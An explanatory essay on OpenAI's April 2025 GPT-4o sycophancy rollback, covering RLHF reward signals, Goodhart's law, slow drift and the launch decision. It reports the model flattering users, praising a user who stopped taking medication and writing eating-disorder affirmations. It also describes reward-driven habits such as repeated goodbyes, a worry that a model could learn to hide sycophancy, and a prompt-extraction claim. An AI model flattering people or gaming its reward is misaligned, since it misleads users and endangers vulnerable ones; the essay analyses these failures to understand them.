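# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and what it shows about slower drift

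## Background: training a chatbot on ratings

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, and the company began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed. People still disagree about what the episode shows. The quick reversal could mean that companies catch such failures, or only that this one was hard to miss. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports experts' warnings about sycophancy that is harder to detect.

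### From predicting text to pleasing raters

In pre-training, a developer runs an enormous collection of writing through a language model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. When Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave several base models test questions in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they had to filter out replies in which the model went on to make up more questions.

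Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers, written by people or existing models, and trains the base model to produce similar answers. Reinforcement learning follows, and it doesn't need example answers. The model writes its own responses, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called a reward signal.

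In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the scores trace back to people's judgments. Nobody can read every response that a model writes in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Typically raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The standard way to turn their picks into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a number r and assumes that

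P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two responses have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, they pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high r, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high reward.

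Developers rarely use one signal alone. OpenAI combines several with different weights, and Meta has published the weights it used in one case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a third signal, the predicted chance that a user would tap a heart (the "Love" reaction) on the response. They trained versions with that third weight at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The other two weights did not change, so each increase reduced their share of the total.

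The hearts come from users, whereas ordinary RLHF data comes from paid raters, who usually follow written guidelines and compare responses side by side. Users have no guidelines, usually see only one response, and rarely rate it. In Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand got a heart.

Clicks can also affect how a developer tests a model. Before a release, the developer may run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, and compare the ratings. Even tests that involve no users can depend on clicks. Han and colleagues ran their heart predictor over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and found that its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts across ten model versions. This makes the predictor useful for forecasting hearts, but a fault that people happen to like will raise the reward in training, the score in the offline evaluation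 and the result of the A/B test. Three checks that seem separate can therefore all fail to catch the fault for the same reason.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy here means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The wording follows *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which emphasizes that agreement is not in itself a fault.

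Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan for a café, and the budget leaves out the rent.

- Warmth: "You've clearly put your heart into this. Before you sign anything, though, the budget has no rent in it."
- Politeness: "Could you check the monthly costs? I can't find the rent."
- Warranted agreement: the user thinks breakfast will bring in the most money, the figures bear that out, and the reply agrees.
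- Sycophancy: "This is a brilliant plan, and you're ready to go to the bank."

The warm reply and the sycophantic one may be equally friendly, but the user learns about the rent only from the warm one. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes much the same distinction. According to the passage Georgetown Law quotes, the assistant may empathize with the reasons for a user's view but should not change its own stance just to agree.

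Some researchers define sycophancy more narrowly. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which suits mathematics and is fairly easy to score. This definition would miss most of what OpenAI described in April 2025, when the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The broad definition is harder to apply because somebody must decide what the context calls for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore label the user's claim before they grade the reply, with separate labels for contested claims, matters of faith or value, and private experiences that no outsider can check. They also place replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. One of the middle steps is omission, which matters for subtle cases. A reply can discuss the café's menu and color scheme at length without praising anything false,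 yet never mention rent. Their automated grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 examples, after the labelers had discussed the cases they disagreed on.

Perez and colleagues had already reported sycophancy in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their test, a simulated user describes their background and views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose the answer that fitted the user. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five commercial and open assistants on more natural tasks and found sycophancy in all of them, as reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When asked "Are you sure?", one of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

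Both groups suspected that human preferences cause sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues found evidence that they are part of the cause. They are probably not the only cause, though. Yang and colleagues reran the Perez test at each training stage of three small open models. The base models already sided with the user about 72% of the time (50% would be neutral). After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on preferences, the figure was between 80% and 92%, and the finished models ended between 92% and 94%. These models are far smaller than GPT-4o, and some of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so the result doesn't rule out ratings as a cause. But it does suggest that ratings often amplify a tendency that models have before they are trained on ratings.

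### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. Thumbs-up clicks are ordinarily a decent proxy for good answers, since people tend to dislike answers that fail them. But a proxy tends to become less reliable once it becomes the goal. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

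In the café example, the owner reads that the plan is brilliant, feels good and clicks thumbs-up. If the reply had pointed out the missing rent, the owner might have clicked thumbs-down or nothing. One such click does no harm, but training works on the average of a great many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model praises weak plans 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time, and that users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the praise and 50% of the corrections. In the idealized solution that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If r is the chance of a thumbs-up and β is 10, the share of weak plans that get praise rises from 30% to about 54%. The thumbs-up rate rises from 53% to 55%, which would look like a small improvement on a dashboard, but the share of owners who hear about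 the missing rent falls from 70% to 46%.

By the same mathematics, the size of the shift depends on how often the model already gives both kinds of answer, so training has little to amplify if the model almost never praises a weak plan.

Meta's experiment shows the effect with real users. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, presumably because people like to end a pleasant chat with one. In the version with the heaviest weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. This version did best of the three on hearts, which rose by 28%, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score also comes from a reward model, so it is another proxy.

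Optimizing a proxy can still improve the underlying goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which yields a team with less talent than the players' heights would suggest, but still some. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error and works out when optimizing the measure makes the result worse. If the errors follow a bell curve, pushing the measure up still improves the goal a little. If extreme errors are common enough, more common than extreme values of the goal itself, a better score goes with a worse result among the very highest scorers.

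Gao and colleagues looked for the turning point in language models. Human labels are expensive, so they let one large reward model, which they called the gold model, play the part of the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models while watching the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For the simplest method, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve fitted

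gold score = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, which is a real reason for optimism about this kind of failure.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates, but that gap is only half of the café problem. The café owner is the judge, and a reward model that predicted the owner's clicks perfectly would still favor the bad answer, so more clicks don't fix the problem. OpenAI noted in *Measuring Goodhart's law* that human preferences can themselves miss what matters, but set the issue aside.

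### Drift

Drift here means that a system's behavior moves away from what its developer intends, over one or more updates, because training optimizes a proxy for that intent. In April 2025 the drift happened in one update, and a user could see it in a single reply.

Drift can also be slow and spread across many responses. OpenAI described a harmless case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. A single mention seemed charming, and the pattern was visible only in the counts. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time. Some months later, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, its staff traced the habit to one reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses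 and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to responses without it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when they found the cause.

Undue agreement is harder to count than mentions of goblins, which a word search can find. Whether a reply is unduly agreeable depends on what the user said and whether it was true.

A sudden change can be too small to notice in any one conversation. A single update could raise praise for weak café plans from 30% to 32%, and ten such updates would bring it to 50%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a tester would need roughly 8,400 graded replies from each version to detect one two-point step, but only about 90 to detect the whole rise at once. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can easily find 8,400 replies. It can also compare each release with a fixed older version instead of the previous one, so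 that small increases add up. Both methods work only if the company has already decided to grade praise for weak plans.

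## The April 25 update: how it was trained and why it was released

OpenAI had no such grade among its launch tests in April 2025. Its May 2 post, published a week after the release, gives the fullest account of what it did test and how it trained the update. A shorter post from April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, differs from it on a point that matters for the cause. Both posts are OpenAI's accounts of its own mistake. Reporters and outside researchers have added some details, but none that would settle what the cause was.

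### What went into the update

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. To make an update, its staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it for launch. The April candidates included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

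OpenAI singled out one change, an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It reasoned, sensibly, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It did not explain how it turned clicks into scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guessed that the company had trained a reward model to predict the clicks. Since users rate single responses, such a model would have to estimate the chance of a thumbs-up instead of learning from pairs of responses. Lambert thought this unusual but possible, and Meta's heart predictor works this way. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, a response, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user had left a heart.

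Clicks may favor agreement more than paid raters' judgments do because users are judging answers to their own prompts. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of the three researchers behind the overoptimization experiments with the gold model, who thinks this overlap probably causes sycophancy. A paid rater has nothing invested in a stranger's café plan, but the owner may have been dreaming about it for years. Schulman also called the question understudied, so this is an informed guess.

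OpenAI believed that ratings can reward flattery, and also that the changes, taken together, had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not identify that signal. Meta's published design shows how one signal can restrain another. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely give a refusal a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, gained little, and decided to rely on their separate safety signal to counteract the flaw. This can work as long as the restraining signal keeps enough influence. In the version with the heaviest weight on hearts, safety made up 23% of the total weight instead of 30%, and helpfulness 54% instead of 70%. The safety score fell in both versions trained on hearts.

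### How two tolerable changes can add up

OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model can answer the café owner in two ways. The frank answer mentions the missing rent, and the flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.3 higher, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the frank answer's overall lead is

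(1 − w) × 0.3 − w × 0.5 = 0.3 − 0.8w.

The frank answer's lead reaches zero at w = 0.375. When ratings carry less than 37.5% of the weight, the frank answer earns more reward and training favors it. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though neither signal's scores for the two answers have changed.

The tipping point also depends on the gap between the two answers' scores on the primary signal. If that gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the flattering answer scores higher overall once ratings carry more than 28.6% of the weight (0.2 divided by 0.7).

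Suppose that ratings start with 20% of the weight and the engineers try two changes. One raises the weight on ratings to 30%. The other leaves the weights alone but narrows the primary signal's gap to 0.2. In this invented example, a memory feature might narrow the gap if the model used what it had stored about the owner's hopes to write praise so specific that the primary signal wrongly scored some of it as help.

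| Version | Weight on ratings | Primary signal's gap | Frank answer's overall lead | Weak plans praised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.20 | 0.3 | +0.14 | 10% |
| More weight on ratings | 0.30 | 0.3 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Narrower gap | 0.20 | 0.2 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Both changes | 0.30 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 32% |

The frank answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both, because each change reduces its initial lead of 0.14 by 0.08. The changes don't need to interact for this to happen. Engineers who tested each change separately and checked only which answer came out ahead would approve both, though measuring the lead would show that each change cut it by more than half.

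The last column applies the formula from the earlier café example, with β at 10 and a starting model that praises 30% of weak plans. The first three recipes lower that share and the last raises it slightly, so whether training suppresses or amplifies flattery depends on the sign of the lead. But either change alone nearly doubles the share of weak plans that get praise, from 10% to 19%. Someone who counted flattering answers could therefore have objected to each change before anyone combined them. A test of general quality could easily miss the increase, particularly if the model had also improved at mathematics.

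A real training run involves a huge number of prompts and possible answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that, for this case, Shapira and colleagues show that whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends on the covariance between endorsement of the user's view and the learned reward across the starting model's responses. To a first approximation, the model becomes more sycophantic if responses that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than responses that don't.

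The weighted sum also leaves out how easily a model can raise each score. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". A model can adopt a more flattering tone in almost any answer, but to be correct more often it has to solve problems it used to get wrong. A modest weight on ratings could therefore account for much of what changes in training. "Always" is too strong, and Lambert offers no measurements, but Meta's results fit a weaker version of the claim. With hearts weighted at 0.1, about 9% of the total, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. When Han and colleagues read their models' responses, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone.

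Han and colleagues also suggest replacing the sum with a condition, so that training would optimize for hearts only among responses that already score well on helpfulness. In the café example, if the frank answer scores high enough on helpfulness and the flattering one does not, training would favor the frank answer no matter how much weight ratings had. The condition still relies on the primary signal to tell the two answers apart, so it becomes less useful as their scores on that signal get closer.

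### The tests before launch

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on an update before release, among them offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results on these evaluations generally looked good, including on those that tested behavior.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them dealt with direct harm by a malicious user. With sycophancy, the person at risk is an ordinary user who may well enjoy the answer. OpenAI also tested how models responded to questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mostly to track progress, not to decide whether a model could launch. It had no sycophancy score, and one used the same way might not have stopped the launch. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but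 their work had not become part of the launch process.

The Model Spec in force at the time, as quoted by Fortune, already included the rule that "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though other researchers had been publishing such tests since 2022.

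The last check was a small A/B test, and OpenAI said the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a fuller account. Engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, then picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tried them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

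By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company began tracking usage this way in early 2023. He said the decision was controversial at first because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. A spokesperson said the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do come back to a product because it is useful, but they also come back to things that flatter them.

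HH's win in OpenAI's A/B tests may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. The tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The clicks added little to what OpenAI already knew if training had already rewarded HH for earning them. Han and colleagues found that thumbs-up feedback and return visits were correlated in Meta's chatbot, even though a user has to decide separately to open the app again the next day. When a new user's share of thumbs-up feedback on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. This correlation doesn't prove that pleasing answers bring people back, but it means that OpenAI could not treat clicks and return visits as unrelated evidence in HH's favor.

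Even if no reward signal contains return rates, a company that builds five versions and releases the one with the highest return rate will tend to select for habits that bring people back, good or bad. This helps reconcile two reports that seem to conflict. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that, judging by conversations with people who train model behavior at the leading companies, user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that return rates counted heavily when OpenAI assessed the April update. They can both be right if the people who design the training ignore return rates but the people who choose which version to release do not.

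### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Only hands-on testing picked up the problem. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with each new model, partly to find faults that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI wrote that some of these testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. It said they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

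Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team thought HH was off. They write that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. A Slack discussion may not have counted as a formal flag in the testing process, and OpenAI may have later summarized a complaint about over-the-top language as a concern about tone. The company also had a reason to describe the warning as vague. But some of the employees spoke anonymously, about six months later, when everyone knew what the problem had been.

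The difference affects the lesson for slower drift. If the testers only felt uneasy and couldn't say why, a measurement of sycophancy might have given the company something to act on. If they named the problem and were overruled, OpenAI already had the information but lacked a rule that gave the testers' judgment enough weight against good metrics. A subtler change would be harder to stop, because testers would be less likely to notice it and would have a weaker case if they did.

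OpenAI says it had to decide whether to release the update when evaluations and A/B test results were positive but some testers had raised subjective concerns. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. It said the qualitative assessments "were hinting at something important" and the A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

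The decision to release the update was less strange at the time than it looks now. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of measurements to look at before a release, most of them good. Researchers spend their careers improving such scores, and Lambert thinks they find it natural to trust them over a gut feeling. Odd behavior in new models is also common and hard to pin down. The testers' unease deserved more weight if they had rarely felt it about updates that turned out fine, but OpenAI didn't say how often they had. Still, a delay would have done little harm, and the testers could have used the time to collect examples. Managers could then have read HH's replies to a dozen café plans and judged for themselves whether the concern was justified.

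OpenAI's public announcement gave outsiders little information about the update. The *Model Release Notes* entry for April 25 listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It did not mention user ratings as a reward signal. The proactivity it described may even be the trait that Model Behavior disliked, the model's eagerness to keep a conversation going. Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI claimed better "vibes" but shared no new benchmarks, because the improvements were hard to quantify. The new version was also available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the interface that developers use to run models from their own software, so outside researchers could not easily run large automated tests on it.

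### Was it the system prompt?

In the first days, many outsiders blamed the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A company can change it without new training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a statement by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an antidote. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text from before and after the fix. The old prompt included an instruction to try to match the user's vibe and tone, while the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, credited the new wording with the return to normal.

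McLaughlin worked at OpenAI, so the idea was reasonable. But Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was temporary while the company withdrew the model. Other observers had pointed out that the phrase was in the prompt long before April. Lambert notes that the update changed the model itself as well as the prompt.

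We can't infer much about the cause from the new prompt's success, because an instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whatever its source. If the phrase about vibes had been there for months while the model flattered less, it can't explain the sudden change by itself. It could still have made matters worse, since a model that training had made more flattering might respond more strongly to such an instruction. Separating the effects of the training and the prompt would require running the old and new models with each prompt and counting the flattering answers. None of these accounts includes such a test.

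Adler raised a different worry with Goldman about fixes of this kind. Telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Adler offered no evidence that this had happened to GPT-4o. If it did, the crude flattery that made people complain would disappear first and the milder kind would remain.

### Had OpenAI used ratings before?

On May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update had introduced an "additional" reward signal based on user ratings. Three days earlier, it had described using ratings as normal practice, writing that it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec by incorporating signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In an August 2024 release note, OpenAI also wrote that it was experimenting with new research methods "based on user feedback", though this could mean many things besides ratings. Willison took the May post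 to mean that OpenAI had apparently never used ratings this way before, which surprised him because it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

The statements can all be true. OpenAI may have used ratings earlier to select training examples or compare versions, and first used them as a direct reward in April. Or it may already have had one signal based on ratings and added another. The outcome in the worked example is the same if ratings start with zero weight. The frank answer leads by 0.3, adding ratings at a 30% weight cuts the lead to 0.06, and the narrower gap puts it 0.01 behind.

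How long ratings had been used in training matters for the question of slow drift, however. If the ratings signal was new in April, the episode was a sudden fault with a recent cause, which is the easiest kind to trace. If ratings had shaped the model for longer, they had also influenced earlier versions, including the March version that OpenAI restored, and April was when a gradual change became too large to overlook. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

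It doesn't settle how much the ratings contributed, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined HH's ingredients and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. That fits the May 2 post but is more definite, since OpenAI wrote only that each of several changes may have played a part. OpenAI also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The reporters don't give the weights or say whether anyone retrained the model with less weight on ratings to see if the flattery went away. More generally, Shapira and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether sycophancy grows because of the learned reward, the optimization method or the two together.

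In its April post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that would help depends on how satisfaction is measured. HH did well on daily return visits, so a company that used those as its measure would have had one more reason to release it. Flattery might have different effects over months, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

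In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. Staff took responses to the same task with and without creature words and compared how each reward signal scored them. The signal for the "Nerdy" personality scored responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. OpenAI could get firmer evidence about the April update by comparing the scores for frank and flattering answers in the same way, to see which signals favored flattery and by how much. Neither of its 2025 posts includes such a comparison.

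## How the problem was noticed and reversed

OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing which part of the training had gone wrong. It finished releasing the new model on a Friday, and every ChatGPT user was back on an older version by late the following Tuesday. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's May 2 post. The rest come from X posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which appear in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update* (2025).

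| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI completed the rollout. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Users posted examples of flattery while OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback. Late on Sunday, Altman called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. |
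| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman reported that all free users had the earlier version, with paid users to follow. OpenAI published its first explanation. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI published its longer explanation. |

OpenAI wrote that the problem was clear by Sunday, but Altman had heard about it sooner. According to Briefly's *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, a digest of a news report, a user complained of a "yes-man like" persona less than ten minutes after Friday's announcement, and Altman agreed. By Saturday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) had reported that he admitted the model "glazes too much" (glazing is slang for heavy flattery) and promised a fix.

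A complaint that early may not have been about the new version alone. The rollout had begun on Thursday, so the user could have had a day with it. But Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in his Sunday post, and CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* describes a user who complained in late March that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and cold to sounding like a youth pastor. The dates therefore show only how long the April 25 update lasted, not how long ChatGPT had been flattering people.

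### What the model wrote

Nearly all the public examples are screenshots or text that users posted. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages or custom instructions that encouraged the reply, and it is easy to fake.

In one mild example, which CTV News took from a screengrab, a user asked ChatGPT a list of questions about the Beatles and Wings, then asked about its extravagant praise. ChatGPT denied that the praise was undeserved, compared the user to "serious thinkers, good philosophers, and real historians", and added, "Your questions really are that incredible."

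The best-known example is a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". On April 30, Willison (2025) quoted the reply at length from Reddit and linked to the prompt, so anyone could have tried it while the model was still available. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. The plan was a joke, and playing along with a joke isn't sycophancy, but advice to invest real money would be harder to excuse. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the model suggested putting in $30,000, but that figure appears in the title of the Reddit post, not in the passage Willison quoted.

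A more serious case involved a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening. "I am so proud of you," ChatGPT replied, according to a screenshot on Reddit, and it praised the courage it takes to leave an easy path. CNN (2025) and Windows Central quoted the exchange, though Windows Central noted that it had seen only a snippet of the conversation. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reported for the BBC that OpenAI declined to comment on the exchange. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* cited the BBC and wrote only that ChatGPT "appeared to say" it was proud. All four reports seem to rely on the same screenshot, so they don't independently confirm the exchange.

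Some users tested the model by pretending to have mental health problems. One claimed to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* VentureBeat describes another user who feigned paranoid delusions and received praise for their clarity and self-trust. These users were not in danger, but the replies are evidence of how the model might have answered someone who was.

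The claim that ChatGPT supported terrorism has the weakest evidence of the widely repeated examples. VentureBeat attributes the phrase "open endorsement" to a user and does not quote ChatGPT's reply, and Georgetown Law writes that the model "allegedly" supported terrorist plans.

Any one of these examples could be misleading, but OpenAI confirmed the general pattern when it wrote that the update had validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. The screenshots can't show how common the worst replies were, since people post the replies that shock or amuse them, and OpenAI published no rate.

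### Why people noticed so quickly

The change was sudden, so someone who used ChatGPT on Wednesday and again on Saturday could compare the two versions from memory. They could notice that it was praising a café plan much more than it would have three days earlier, even if they didn't know how much praise the plan deserved. If the same change had been spread over ten updates, they would have compared each version with one that was already a little more flattering.

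Even when the change was sudden, people could notice the praise without minding it. Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and found its replies increasingly over the top, with words like "amazing" and "a game-changer". She wrote that the praise made her feel good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. If the praise had been milder, she might never have wondered about this.

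The flattery was also visible in a single reply. A stranger could tell within seconds what was wrong from a screenshot of the reply about the stick business, without knowing anything about the user or how other versions would have answered. The stranger would also need to read the budget to notice that a reply had left out the café's rent.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI, so somebody was likely to get a reply worth posting. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one user in 100,000 gets an outrageous reply in a week and posts it. A week-long test on 10,000 users would then have about a 90% chance of producing no such posts, while a full release would produce about 5,000 a week. OpenAI has said that its A/B test included a small number of users, but not how many.

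An A/B test averages everyone's clicks, so a few horrified users barely affect the result if many others are pleased, but on social media their posts can be all that anyone sees. This would explain how the same model did well in testing and provoked an outcry days later. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed that many users seemed to like the flattery, and Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, acknowledged that some appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, so BGR's headline about an upgrade that everyone hated was an exaggeration. A fault that is mild in every conversation could go unnoticed in both A/B tests and social media, because users may click thumbs-up and it produces no shocking screenshots.

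The people who objected were also well placed to get a response. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, criticized the model publicly, and Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, reposted concerns about psychological manipulation. Altman was reading and answering complaints on X. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduced a post calling GPT-4o the most misaligned model anyone had released. Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. A less popular chatbot with the same fault might not have drawn this attention.

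OpenAI says it was also watching internal signals over the weekend, including user feedback, but it doesn't say which of them revealed the problem. Users' clicks had favored the model in testing, so average click data seems unlikely to have alerted OpenAI. ChatGPT was also an unreliable source on its own behavior. When Chris Smith of BGR asked it about the problem on Monday, it denied being a sycophant, then searched the web at his request, found the complaints and agreed that sycophancy was a real problem. OpenAI had probably changed the system prompt by then, which makes the denial harder to interpret, but ChatGPT still gave both answers in one conversation.

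On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. Its automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". The release note doesn't define these, but they presumably mark material that may break the company's rules. This kind of monitoring can catch a problem even if no user complains, but it would probably not flag praise for a bad café plan, which breaks no obvious content rule.

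### Changing the prompt and restoring the old model

OpenAI's two remedies acted on different parts of the system. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how likely each possible reply is, given the model's input text. The system prompt is part of that text, so OpenAI could rewrite it to influence replies quickly and keep whatever the update had improved.

But the weights were still as training had left them. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that prompting alone can't reverse sycophancy once fine-tuning has built it into the weights. He is probably right that a prompt can't remove the tendency, though it can do a good deal to suppress it. In a Reddit Q&A hours after the rollback, Jang said that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to reliably produce behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. The café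 owner who forgot the rent and the one whose figures are sound both get a model with the same instruction to avoid flattery, and the model still has to tell them apart.

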